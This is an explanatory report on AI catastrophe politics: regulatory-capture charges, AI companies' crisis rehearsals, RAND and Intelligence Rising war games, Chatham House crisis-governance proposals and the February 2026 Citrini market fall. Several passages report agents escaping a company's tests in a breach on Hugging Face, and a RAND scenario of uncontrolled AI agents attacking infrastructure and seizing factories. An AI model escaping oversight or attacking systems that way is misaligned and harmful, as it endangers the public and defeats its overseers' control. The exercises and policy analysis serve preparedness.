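David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term means that an industry has shaped the rules to suit itself. Safety rules could favour large AI companies because they can afford to comply more easily than small ones. If audits and embedded evaluators cost each company $50 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on them, while one with $100 million would spend half. A law can reduce this problem by exempting smaller companies from its most expensive duties, as California's SB 53 does.

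Critics who want more regulation have similar suspicions. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous. But he points out that when Amodei proposed to slow the race, Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) thinks Trump is foolish to reject regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

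The details of a proposal are better evidence of capture than its author's motives. In June, OpenAI published a plan for federal regulation that would override state laws. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI had worked out the override far more fully than the methods for measuring danger, the thresholds or the institutions that would do the assessing. A company trying to escape tougher state laws would write such a plan, but an override is also much easier to draft than a reliable test of a model's safety.

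The idea that companies invent dangers to advertise their products doesn't fit the breach. Hugging Face detected and announced the attack before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible, and METR and Redwood read the agents' transcripts. OpenAI also faces a Senate investigation and a lawsuit from California's attorney general over the breach. The non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology filed another suit in September, which OpenAI calls "completely without merit".

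Coxon answered the charge of marketing by telling Axios that he had left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. He still owns shares in OpenAI, but his post accusing that company of gambling with people's lives is unlikely to raise their value.

Amodei defends Anthropic by saying it has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of safety, and has already begun working with embedded evaluators. These are sacrifices, but they don't show that the company has slowed down. Fortune (2026) reported in September that Anthropic and OpenAI had taken steps to pause training while they investigated their incidents, and that both were also said to be working on more powerful models.

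Kokotajlo gave the senators a way to tell real restraint from capture or public relations. If companies are pacing themselves, he said, their progress towards automating AI research will visibly slow. By that measure, Anthropic was not yet pacing itself in October, when METR found that it was improving its models about twice as fast as before. That was only a month after Amodei's first essay, so the next assessment will be a fairer test.

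## Planning for the aftermath of an AI disaster

Executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies have been privately rehearsing for the political fallout from an AI disaster, as Curi (2026) reported in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* on 9 October. The disaster they have in mind is most likely a cyberattack large enough to cut people off from their banks, the internet, power or water. It could begin with agents escaping from a company's tests, as in the Hugging Face breach, or with a criminal finding an unexpected use for a model already on the market.

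The planners assumed that an already wary public would turn against AI companies and their leaders, and against President Trump for his reluctance to regulate AI. They expected the Democrats, who were about to win both houses of Congress, to try to shut AI down quickly but struggle to do so. Many members of Congress know little about AI, the economy depends heavily on data centre construction, and no law can recall open models that people have already downloaded.

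Most of the effort goes into educating members of Congress. The executives thought regulation had no chance of passing in October, but they wanted to influence the laws that politicians would turn to after a first disaster. This is closer to lobbying than to emergency planning, since briefing senators doesn't make a company better at restoring a hospital's water supply. OpenAI described its own exercises more broadly, saying that its teams work through a range of scenarios, which are "not treated as inevitable" but help it prepare. Anthropic declined to comment.

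Many industry insiders told Curi that they expected a major event in the next six to 12 months. The 12 months end on 9 October 2027, so as of December 2026 it is too early to say whether they were right. It may be hard to say even then, because "major event" has no agreed meaning.

### A crisis in two hours

The companies have not published accounts of their sessions, but RAND has documented similar ones in detail. Its "Day After" exercises put officials and experts into an invented AI crisis. Girven, who works on the series, counted 52 sessions across nine scenarios in about a year. *"Day After" AGI Games* reports that RAND has now run hundreds.

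Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, describe four sessions of a scenario called "Robot Insurgency", which RAND ran over two months from the spring of 2025. Each lasted two hours and went like this:

1. Ten to 16 people take the roles of the US president's most senior security advisers. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor, who chairs the meeting. Nobody has to prepare. The story takes place 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like the present.
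2. An expert briefs the players. A cyberattack has hit driverless cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems. In Los Angeles 26 people are dead, other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible.
3. The players question the expert, discuss options that their fictional staff have drawn up, and agree on advice for the president.
4. The story jumps forward a week. Investigators have confirmed that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents are spreading around the world and taking over factories, and they have not communicated with anyone. The players have to advise the president again.
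5. The facilitator asks the players what they now think of their first decisions. Some RAND exercises also ask what a government could have done beforehand.

Notetakers record the discussion, and analysts later compare the sessions to find the questions that kept coming up.

In all four sessions, the players first asked who was behind the attack. If it was China, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to prevent a Chinese move against Taiwan. If it was terrorists, they wanted an international coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they needed China's help within days to lock down networks. The government could not do all of these at once, and a president who wrongly blamed China would spend the first week preparing to fight a country whose help she needed.

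Some steps made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that might be infected, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. But the players said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive responses, even disruptive ones. All four groups wanted to shut down vulnerable machines but doubted that the government could do it, or even knew which machines were most at risk.

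Once the groups knew the attacker was an AI, they all wanted to strike back but had little idea how. Suggestions ranged from cutting off one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. Every group also wished the United States had already set up a private channel to Beijing for this kind of emergency. Two groups discussed what to tell the public and could not agree. Some players wanted citizens to destroy suspect machines, while others feared this would wreck equipment the country needed for its recovery.

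Smith and colleagues present these as first insights, and the sessions were small. Current and former officials filled only 17 of the 50 places, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled the rest. RAND wrote both halves of the story in advance, so the players never faced an opponent who reacted to their decisions.

### Playing against rivals

Intelligence Rising, a game that researchers at Oxford and Cambridge began developing in 2017, has competing teams. Usually two play governments, such as the United States and China, and two play technology companies. In each turn, a team picks two policy actions and decides how to spend its research effort, without knowing what the others have chosen. It can keep some of its choices secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, using each team's budget and its scores for soft, military and cyber power. If a Chinese company tries to steal an American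 rival's model, for example, the facilitator might compare the two sides' cyber power before deciding whether the theft succeeds.

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, including four with AI companies and two with insurers. Players who ran companies often stressed safety when talking to governments but gave it low priority inside the firm. Governments tended to act late. Teams regularly stole one another's models or research secrets, and the side losing the race often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. Good endings almost always required rivals to cooperate, which they usually did only when a government forced them to.

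The same people designed the game, ruled on the players' moves and wrote the paper. A facilitator who expects thefts to succeed will tend to let them. The facilitators also filled in the record form for only 17 of the 43 games, so much of the paper depends on memory. Five games took place at effective altruism conferences, and most of the others included people who worked on AI or were training to. The recurring storylines may therefore reflect this community's expectations more than how a real cabinet would act. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems.

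They also report that running the games made them much more worried that a race over AI could lead to war, and more willing to accept China winning such a race if an agreement protected the independence of Western states. In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, Avin (2024) had already judged that role-play and similar methods might be the most promising way to explore what AI could bring, as long as they were realistic and used good data. A game can make people consider a possibility they had neglected, but playing it doesn't show how likely that possibility is.

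### Do exercises change what people do later?

Disasters are rare, so researchers seldom get to compare a rehearsal with a real event, but they could in Manchester in 2017. On 22 March, 108 health workers, mainly commanders, attended a tabletop exercise on an incident with about 400 casualties. A week later, staff took part in a live exercise based on a bombing and gun attack at Manchester airport, in which they had to distribute 187 simulated casualties between hospitals in real time. Both exercises used a new plan that set in advance how many patients each hospital would take. On 22 May, a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena, and another 116 needed treatment.

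*The role of emergency preparedness exercises* (Skryabina, Betts and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 86 people who had responded to terrorist attacks in 2017, nearly all of them in Manchester, and interviewed 21. The new plan was still unfinished when the bomb went off. One responder said that officials would not have dared to use it without the confidence they had gained from the live exercise. Using the plan meant that ambulance controllers did not have to ring each hospital to ask how many patients it could take. Another responder had learned in the exercise to keep operating theatre space free for head injuries, did so after the bombing, and believed that this saved lives.

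The live exercise seems to have helped far more than the tabletop one. Of the 28 survey respondents who attended it, 24 said it improved their ability to respond. Only five of the 13 who attended the tabletop exercise said the same of that one, and three of those five had been to both.

The survey gives weaker support than the interviews. Skryabina and colleagues compared people who had attended an exercise with people who had not, using 18 measures of how well the response had gone and how well prepared they were. The groups differed only in how well they thought their own training had prepared them. Almost everyone in both groups said their role had been clear. Skryabina and colleagues call their evidence "strong" and "objective", but most of it is volunteers' opinions of their own performance.

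Other research has the same gap. In *Design, Facilitation, and Evaluation of Tabletop Exercises for Prehospital Mass Casualty Preparedness*, Prashanth, AlRahma and colleagues (2026) found only 13 studies that met their criteria. Ten measured what participants thought of the exercise, and ten measured what they learned. Only two measured whether participants later behaved differently, and three measured whether results improved.

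Manchester's staff also had advantages that AI planners lack. They had a written plan to practise. The real attack came only two months after the rehearsal and closely resembled it, and one responder doubted that the training would have worked as well after six months. In an AI exercise, the players mostly discover that no plan exists, which helps only if somebody then writes one. Smith and colleagues intend to give future players draft plans to criticise. Even a well-rehearsed plan can be for the wrong disaster, as Britain found when it faced a coronavirus after preparing mainly for influenza.

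### Writing the rules in advance

A government might also want to have international rules on AI ready. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that binding global rules are nearly impossible at present. The United States and China each want to win, and China can't accept inspections that would let outsiders see a model's weights. Smaller powers would rather have access to AI than restrain it. International bodies can't enforce anything, companies know far more than regulators, and governments disagree even about basic facts.

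A crisis could change this, because leaders have to decide quickly and opponents find it harder to block them. But such moments pass, so Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to prepare the rules and institutions in advance. They draw lessons from three earlier crises.

In the financial crisis of 2007–08, every major economy faced failing banks and frozen credit at the same time, so all of them had a reason to cooperate. Experts understood how the crisis was spreading, and existing central banks and finance ministries had the power to act fast. The G20 group of large economies became the main forum for coordination, a new Financial Stability Board replaced a weaker body, and the Basel III agreement introduced new capital requirements for banks. Poorer countries had little say in the new rules, although the crisis had hit them too. For AI, the paper concludes that governments should build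 technical expertise and institutions now, and that countries left out of the negotiations will have rules imposed on them.

WannaCry was malicious software that attackers used to lock people's files and demand payment in bitcoin. In May 2017 it infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. It cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million and the world perhaps $8 billion, although Microsoft had issued a fix two months earlier. An independent researcher stopped it spreading by buying a web domain. Britain's new National Cyber Security Centre had enough technical credibility to coordinate the response, much of which went through informal contacts with companies. Britain then centralised its handling of cyber emergencies, but little changed internationally, because no world body had the authority or a plan. Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that a narrow technical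 crisis can be easier to manage than a broad one, and that countries need both strong national teams and links between those teams set up in advance.

The paper's example of failure is COVID-19, which killed at least seven million people, and perhaps several times as many. Yet governments mostly acted alone, competing for vaccines and blaming one another for the outbreak. The World Health Organization could not compel anyone to cooperate, and many people distrusted the experts. Countries have since adopted a Pandemic Agreement, but its guidance on vital matters such as fair access to vaccines is missing or not binding. The paper's lesson is that a huge disaster may produce few lasting rules if people dispute its cause and have no trusted institution to turn to.

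Wilkinson and colleagues derive from these cases four features of a crisis likely to lead to lasting rules. The problem is undeniable, it harms all the major powers about equally, it happens in a field where people accept expert advice, and suitable institutions already exist. The disaster AI executives have been rehearsing could easily harm some major powers much more than others. If a cyberattack blacked out only American cities, China might see an advantage in it.

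### What Chatham House would prepare

The central proposal is for "off-the-shelf" agreements, which diplomats would draft in calm times and governments would adopt in an emergency. Each would have a fixed core of main obligations and terms, with optional parts for different crises. For example, a part on runaway agents might require each country to disconnect infected servers within six hours, hand over its records and send technicians to a joint team. (The details are invented.) Existing bodies would check compliance where possible. Governments would also agree on "red lines", levels of danger that would trigger emergency procedures.

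Wilkinson and colleagues make several other proposals:

- National AI safety institutes, most of which now test models and advise, should get formal duties in a crisis and enough money to carry them out.
- AI companies should build in "circuit breakers", which interrupt a model when it starts to produce something dangerous, and "kill switches", which shut a system down.
- Governments should set up private channels for emergencies, like the hotline between Moscow and Washington, and cross-border teams of technical experts.
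- Companies should have trusted ways of telling governments about failures, and should agree in advance on what each will do in a crisis.
- Allied countries should be able to investigate an incident together and announce jointly who or what caused it.

The last of these would help with the question that RAND's players could not answer in their first turn. Kill switches are more doubtful. Some members of Congress from both parties support a bill to require them, but Curi reports that experts question whether anyone could turn off every AI system.

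Wilkinson and colleagues cite the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which phases down a group of chemicals used in refrigeration, as a precedent for ready-made agreements. A full draft existed years before governments were ready to agree, which made the final deal quicker. This is good evidence that having a draft helps, but they do not point to any crisis that persuaded governments to agree. The example supports drafting AI rules now even if no disaster ever happens.

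### How often do disasters lead to good rules?

Three chosen cases can't show how often crises lead to good rules. Wilkinson and colleagues picked theirs to differ in scale and in the kind of response, so the mixture of success and failure reflects their choice. If only five of the last 100 international crises had led to good rules, a researcher could still assemble a similar set by picking one of those five, along with one partial success and one failure. Wilkinson and colleagues don't claim to have measured a success rate, and they warn that crises have not reliably produced good governance. But their case for preparing depends partly on how often a crisis offers a real opportunity to improve it.

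The four features have a similar weakness. Wilkinson and colleagues derived them from the cases they explain, so they still need testing on others. Chernobyl, which the paper cites as a success, doesn't fit them neatly. The 1986 explosion at the Soviet nuclear plant did far more harm to the Soviet Union and Europe than to the United States, and everyone could see which country was to blame. It still led to binding international agreements on nuclear safety, so equal harm may help but can't be essential.

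A larger study of natural disasters found no general tendency for them to lead to reform. Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021), in *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*, examined 85 countries that had graded their own progress on disaster policy between 2007 and 2015. Countries that had suffered more disasters than usual, or worse ones, did not improve more than the others and, if anything, improved slightly less. About three-quarters of the countries reported progress, so much reform happened without unusually frequent or severe disasters.

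The comparison with AI is loose. Floods and storms are familiar, the governments assigned the grades themselves, and the study covered national policies, not treaties. An average across 85 countries could also hide a few disasters that changed a great deal. Wilkinson and colleagues could reply that they are writing about rare shocks of that kind. *Architecture Without an Architect* (2026) agrees with them that major change in global institutions requires a crisis, but notes that action on climate change has remained difficult despite fairly clear scientific agreement.

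A disaster might even speed up the race to build powerful AI. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models rivals who would all suffer from a disaster, whoever caused it. Suppose one of two companies is bound to build superintelligence first. The more careful company thinks it would have a 10% chance of causing a disaster, and its rival a 20% chance. If a disaster would do the careful company 100 units of harm, its expected harm is 10 units if it wins the race and 20 if it loses, a difference of 10. After a smaller accident, it raises its estimate of the harm from a disaster to 200 units. Its expected harm is now 20 units if it wins and 40 if it loses, so it has more reason to hurry. If it thought both companies equally dangerous, the accident would not affect its reason to hurry, because its expected harm would rise by the same amount whether it won or lost.

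The model leaves out fear, public anger and the possibility that both companies stop. In the model, a severe enough accident could also slow the race by leading governments to make companies liable for the harm they cause. On this point it supports Chatham House's position, because the accident matters mainly for the rules that follow it.

Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that governments that wait for a crisis could also lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide to use it. Chips spread to more places, better methods make powerful models cheaper to build, and nobody can take back a dangerous model once it is public. It may be impossible to tell when governments have lost this ability. If Barnett is right, even a well-drafted treaty that takes effect after the first disaster could come too late. Wilkinson and colleagues would prefer governments to act earlier, and describe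 their own approach as "explicitly second-best".

### Rules made in a hurry

Frightened governments can also do too much. The paper mentions the attacks of 11 September 2001 as a shock that changed financial monitoring and security cooperation around the world. The attacks also led to the Patriot Act in the United States, which was signed 45 days later. One section let investigators demand business records relevant to a terrorism inquiry. From 2006 the National Security Agency used it to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, including those of people not suspected of anything. The public found out in 2013. The following year, a federal review board reported that it knew of no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a terrorism investigation. In 2015 an appeals court ruled that the law had never authorised the programme, and Congress ended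 it.

Something similar could happen after an AI disaster. If a criminal used an open model to shut down a power grid, a government might ban all open models. People defending other grids would then lose access to them, while the criminal kept a copy. RAND's players felt pressure to act drastically even in an invented crisis. In the exercise that Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) describe in another *Infinite Potential* report, some players thought that the first country to build artificial general intelligence would gain a lasting advantage. They favoured an aggressive response that would have bypassed usual government procedures.

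Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to have emergency powers. Officials could demand data from companies at short notice, restrict AI systems temporarily and call on other countries for help. The powers would take effect automatically under conditions set in advance, so a government could not declare an emergency whenever it suited. Courts would limit the powers, others would scrutinise their use, and strict transparency rules would apply. The paper says the aim is not to escape democratic accountability.

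The phone records programme suggests that the most important of these safeguards is a duty to publish a full account within a fixed time. A court repeatedly approved the programme, but the court sat in secret and heard only the government's side. The section of the law behind the programme had an expiry date, but Congress kept extending it. The programme ended only after the public learned of it. In an AI emergency, officials would have strong reasons for secrecy, because much of the evidence would involve security flaws or companies' confidential information. A duty to publish by a deadline would therefore protect people better than a general promise of transparency.

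Automatic triggers can also activate emergency powers by mistake. Suppose a real AI emergency happens once in ten years, and officials check each week whether the conditions for using the powers have been met. If they wrongly decide that the conditions have been met in 1% of the 520 or so weeks, the powers will take effect by mistake about five times for every real emergency. A government could reduce the damage by letting the trigger activate only mild measures, such as demands for data, and requiring a minister and a judge to approve anything stronger within a day or two.

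Having a draft ready doesn't guarantee a good law. The Patriot Act passed quickly partly because officials already had a list of powers they wanted. Wilkinson and colleagues say that those who prepare for a crisis will shape the rules that follow, and the AI companies evidently agree. If the companies' drafts are the only ones available after a disaster, legislators in a hurry will start from those. Governments could publish their own drafts now, while critics still have time to find the faults.

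## The February 2026 market fall after a scenario of economic crisis

On Sunday 22 February 2026, Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published a scenario in which AI causes an economic crisis, and American share prices fell the next day. *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026) is written as a memo dated 30 June 2028 that looks back on the crisis. James van Geelen, who runs the firm, developed it with Alap Shah, an AI entrepreneur and investor, according to eFinancialCareers' *Citrini Research's apocalyptic Substack came from an ex-Citadel analyst early to AI*. The memo's preface calls it "a scenario, not a prediction". By the memo's date, American unemployment has reached 10.2%, and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, is 38% below its October 2026 peak.

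Nobody in the story loses control of AI. The damage comes from AI doing what its customers want, in roughly this order:

1. Companies use AI coding tools to build their own software, or threaten to, and their suppliers have to offer large discounts.
2. The software firms cut staff and spend the savings on AI. Their customers do the same, and then need fewer software licences because they have fewer employees.
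3. In early 2027 AI agents begin shopping on people's behalf. They compare every price and avoid card fees, which hurts delivery apps, travel sites, insurers and payment companies.
4. Professionals who lose their jobs spend less or take worse ones. A product manager who earned $180,000 drives for Uber and makes $45,000. White-collar workers do so much of the spending that a 2% fall in their employment cuts discretionary spending by 3% to 4%.
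5. Companies with falling sales cut more staff and buy more AI, and by the second quarter of 2027 the economy is in recession.
6. Software companies default on loans from private credit funds, which lend outside the banking system. Life insurers hold much of this debt, regulators tighten the rules on it, and markets crash in November 2027.
7. By mid-2028 house prices are falling in cities such as San Francisco, and investors doubt whether even borrowers with excellent credit can repay their mortgages.

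### What happened to share prices

On Monday 23 February the S&P 500 fell 1.04% to 6,837.75, the Nasdaq fell 1.13% and the Dow Jones fell 1.66%, or 822 points, according to the CNBC report copied in juliachencoding's *Feb 23 2026* (2026). IBM fell 13% in its worst day since 2000. The software firms Datadog, CrowdStrike and Zscaler each fell more than 9%, according to Slashdot. *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong with the essay's title, lists falls of 7.2% for American Express, 6.6% for DoorDash and 5.8% for Mastercard, three companies Citrini had named.

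Some of these losses reversed the next day. In the table, Monday's figures for the S&P 500 and IBM are from CNBC's report, and the other price changes are from Rennison's *Bleak research report stokes AI debate on Wall Street* (2026).

| | Monday | Tuesday | Share of Monday's loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.04% | +0.8% | About three-quarters |
| Expedia | −7% | +5% | About two-thirds |
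| IBM | −13% | +3% | About a fifth |
| Datadog | More than −10% | +1.5% | Less than a seventh |

The market fall had other possible explanations besides the essay. President Trump had just decided to raise his global tariffs. Midway through Monday, Anthropic announced new programming abilities for its Claude Code tool, and *AI-linked fears roil some corners of Wall Street* attributes part of IBM's fall to the announcement. The Edge Singapore reports that Nassim Taleb, the writer behind the "Lucretius problem", warned of bankruptcies among software companies on the same day.

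For weeks, investors had also been selling shares in companies that AI might harm. *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again* (Choe, 2026) attributes the S&P 500's 1.6% fall on 12 February to this selling. The index's software sector was already down 27% by then, according to *Friday the 13th brings global selloff in stocks and gold* (Edwards, 2026). So even if the essay caused the index's entire fall on 23 February, it had a smaller effect than ordinary AI news had 11 days earlier.

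The share prices of the companies Citrini named are better evidence that its essay had some effect. American Express, DoorDash and Mastercard fell by an average of 6.5%, which was 5.5 percentage points more than the index, and tariffs are unlikely to explain why a card company did so much worse than the market. But people listed these companies after seeing which shares had fallen, and a fair test would include every company in the essay. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this may have been the first market dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction", and the essay does seem to have been a partial cause.

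Later prices are weak evidence about the essay, because war soon broke out in the Middle East and gave investors another worry. At the end of April, Flight (2026) wrote in *The Economics of Intelligence* of early signs that the market was moving away from the view that AI would displace workers on a large scale.

### Would the chain of events hold?

The fullest rebuttal came from Citadel Securities, a large trading firm. Its *2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026) argues that AI can improve quickly while companies adopt it slowly, because reorganising a business is expensive and regulators intervene. It cites survey data showing that daily use of AI at work was stable, and notes that job advertisements for software engineers were up 11% on the year. It also argues that automating more work would bid up the price of computing, and that companies would keep workers for tasks where computing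 cost more than they did. Citrini, by contrast, assumed that AI would keep getting cheaper.

The most important disagreement is about where the money goes. In Citrini's example, a company that used to spend $100 million on staff and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million and $20 million. Of the $30 million the staff lose, $15 million goes to AI suppliers, and the company keeps the rest or passes it on to customers in lower prices. Suppose the staff would have spent 90% of their $30 million, or $27 million. If the new recipients also spend or invest 90% of it, total demand is unchanged. If they spend or invest only half, demand falls by $12 million. The crisis in the essay depends on something like the second case, and Citrini gives little reason to expect it beyond pointing out that machines buy nothing, although the owners of the machines do.

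Citadel Securities also found a mistake in Citrini's description of "Ghost GDP", output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates through the economy. Measured output can rise only if spending by consumers, companies, governments or foreigners rises with it. This undermines the boom in the first part of the scenario but not the recession that follows, when output falls too.

A formal model published the next month supports one step in the scenario. In *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), a company that automates keeps the whole saving on wages but bears only part of the resulting loss of demand. Suppose ten equal firms sell to one another's workers. One firm replaces a worker on $100,000 with AI that costs $40,000, and the worker then spends $80,000 less. The firm saves $60,000 and loses $8,000 in sales, so it gains $52,000. The ten firms together save $60,000 and lose $80,000 in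 sales. Each firm has a reason to automate, but they are all worse off if they all do. The basic version of the model assumes, however, that company owners spend nothing on what the firms sell, which is close to the point that Citadel Securities disputes.

Governments could also step in. On LessWrong, one reader asked why the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, couldn't create money and hand it out. Another replied that someone who is 95% sure the authorities would get it right should still worry about the remaining 5%. Citadel Securities thinks a lasting slump would require near-total replacement of human labour, no response from government and several other conditions at once. That may be true, but the crisis in the essay could happen under less extreme conditions. American unemployment reached 10% in 2009 after a credit crisis, without any such automation.

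*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts' forecasts differ mainly because they disagree about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. The dispute over the essay is also mainly about what such AI would do to the economy, so faster progress in AI would not settle it.

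### What the economists' panels said

The Clark Center, a research centre at the University of Chicago's business school, regularly polls panels of leading economists and weights their answers by how confident they are. After the market fall, it asked its finance panel whether an AI-driven productivity boom in services over the next five years would "substantially reduce current stock market valuations" for firms with many white-collar employees. *AI and Stock Prices* lists 41 panel members, of whom 36 answered. In May, the centre asked its panel of American economists about AI's effects on jobs and pay in rich countries over ten years, and 41 of the 45 members responded. The results appear in the Clark Center's *A New Kind of AI Worry* and *AI, Jobs, and Education. What Next?* (2026).

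| Statement | Agree or strongly agree | Uncertain | Disagree or strongly disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A boom will substantially reduce the share prices of firms with many white-collar staff | 10% | 61% | 29% |
| AI will substantially raise unemployment | 9% | Almost two-thirds | 25% |
| AI will reduce the earning potential of many high-skilled workers | 51% | 36% | 13% |

Anil Kashyap of Chicago objected that large organisations in Citrini's scenario respond "way, way more quickly than is plausible". John Campbell of Harvard pointed out that a firm can lay people off and keep its value, as long as AI doesn't also destroy what makes customers choose that firm. Haoxiang Zhu of MIT thought such firms would probably lose their pricing power even if they survived, which is close to Citrini's argument about software.

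These answers are weaker evidence against the essay than they look. The Clark Center didn't ask either panel how likely a crisis was, and most of the weighted answers in the first two rows were "uncertain", which is compatible with a scenario about a small chance of disaster. The majority who expected lower earning potential for many high-skilled workers accepted a necessary part of the scenario, though one much less severe than a crash.

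Citrini had answered some of the objections in advance. The essay counters the argument that technology always creates new jobs by saying that AI will be able to do those jobs too. It also has governments acting too late, as they often do. Van Geelen later discussed the essay on the podcast Odd Lots, where a rebuttal by the investor Gavin Baker also came up, according to StationLM's *James van Geelen on His Viral AI Doom Scenario*. But the main defence is in the preface, which says the aim was to prepare readers for "left tail risks", meaning unlikely but very bad outcomes. To refute that defence, critics would have to show that the crisis is not just improbable but impossible, or too improbable to be worth preparing for.

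### The employment data

Official unemployment was 4.3% in the figures that Interactive Brokers discussed in about June 2026, almost the same as in February. This is consistent with the essay, in which the headline rate stays steady throughout 2026 and layoffs surge the following year. However, Citrini's scenario for 2026 does include weak hiring all year, falling real wages and, by October, a 15% drop in job openings to below 5.5 million.

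Evidence on hiring from the first half of the year went against the scenario. Citrini Research itself wrote of "strengthening labor market data" in a memo that summer. SIEPR (2026) reports that Erika McEntarfer, a former head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, told a Stanford conference in the spring that unemployment was rising much more slowly in the occupations most exposed to AI than elsewhere. Real wages did fall, because prices rose faster than hourly pay, which increased 3.4% over the year. But in its memo, Citrini attributed part of the rise in inflation to an energy shock from the Strait of Hormuz, which was unrelated to AI.

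Unemployment may also be the wrong measure. The product manager who drives for Uber counts as employed. Erik Hurst of Chicago told the Clark Center that technologies that displace workers have historically led people to leave the labour force rather than raised unemployment. José Scheinkman of Columbia saw falling demand for new entrants in many of the sectors AI affects, and layoff counts don't include graduates who are never hired. The scenario places the recession and the crash in 2027, so as of December 2026 the data can't show whether they will happen.

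### Was it an overreaction?

An overreaction is a response larger than the information warrants. A steep fall in prices is not an overreaction if the news is bad enough, and a small one can be an overreaction if there was no news. The same test applies to a government that passes a harsh law after a disaster. For share prices, a rough version is

warranted fall = rise in the probability of the disaster × loss if it happens

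The fall is hard to call a panic, because a small change in investors' expectations could justify it. In the essay, the S&P 500 peaks at about 8,000 and then loses 38%, which would leave it near 4,960, or 28% below its level just before publication. If investors had that loss in mind, a rise of about 3.7 percentage points in their estimate of its probability, for example from 2% to 5.7%, would justify a fall of 1.04%. By Tuesday's close the index was down only about 0.25%, which a rise of less than one point would justify. Both figures assume that the essay was the only cause, so its real effect was probably smaller.

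The falls in individual companies' shares are harder to explain. Suppose, for illustration, that the crisis would take 60% off the value of American Express. A fall of 7.2% then implies that investors thought the crisis had become 12 percentage points more likely over a weekend. The essay contained hardly any new facts, and its headlines from Bloomberg and Reuters were made up. Its argument may have been new to some investors, and they might have feared for card fees even without a wider crisis, but 12 points is still a large change for an argument to cause. Expedia's shares fell 7% and rose 5% the next day, and it is hard to see what new information about travel booking could explain the reversal.

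A scenario can contain mistakes without its readers having overreacted to it. Citrini was wrong about "Ghost GDP" and probably about the speed of the collapse. A reader could spot both errors and still sensibly conclude that software loans were riskier than their prices reflected. Readers would be wrong to treat the story as a forecast, or to think it more likely than it was because it was vivid. In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, Krugman compares the episode to Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion, which some listeners took for news. Investors in 2026 mostly knew they were reading fiction. But a trader who thinks a story is nonsense may still sell because they expect others to. This can be sensible for the trader and still push the price too low.

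The evidence therefore suggests that investors overreacted somewhat in particular shares but very little in the market as a whole. The asset manager Aberdeen Investments responded reasonably to a risk that investors had neglected. It added a scenario called "AI eats all the jobs" to its planning scenarios, alongside one in which spending on AI collapses, to which it gave a 15% probability. It credited Citrini with the inspiration but first rebuilt the story on more coherent economics, which few of the people selling on 23 February can have had time to do.

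## Whether talk of catastrophe distorts priorities

Even a sensible response to a disaster scenario takes time and money that could go elsewhere. Critics complain that talk of an AI catastrophe distracts from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions, faked pornography and lost jobs. In June 2023 an editorial in *Nature*, quoted in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Sinha (2026) similarly complained in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?* that safety concerns had "completely hijacked" the debate in September 2026.

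The complaint combines three claims that need different kinds of evidence:

- Warnings of catastrophe make the public less concerned about present harms. Researchers can test this by experiment.
- The warnings divert money and lawmakers' time. Testing this takes records of spending and legislation, and some idea of what would have happened without the warnings.
- The warnings lead to policies that do damage themselves. This depends on what the policies do, and could be true even if nobody is distracted.

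### Public concern about present harms

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the first claim in three online experiments with 10,800 participants, none of whom took part twice. The experiments recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June.

Each experiment had four groups. Three of them each read five headlines, with their opening lines, on one topic: AI as a threat to humanity's existence, its immediate harms, or its benefits. The control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the three sets would differ in topic but not in tone.

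Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. The first study asked whether AI was likely to cause each outcome or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question might mix up likelihood and seriousness, so the second study asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be. The third study asked all three questions.

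If warnings of extinction distract people from immediate risks, people who read the warnings should rate those risks lower. The table shows how the warnings changed the ratings.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Under 0.01 |
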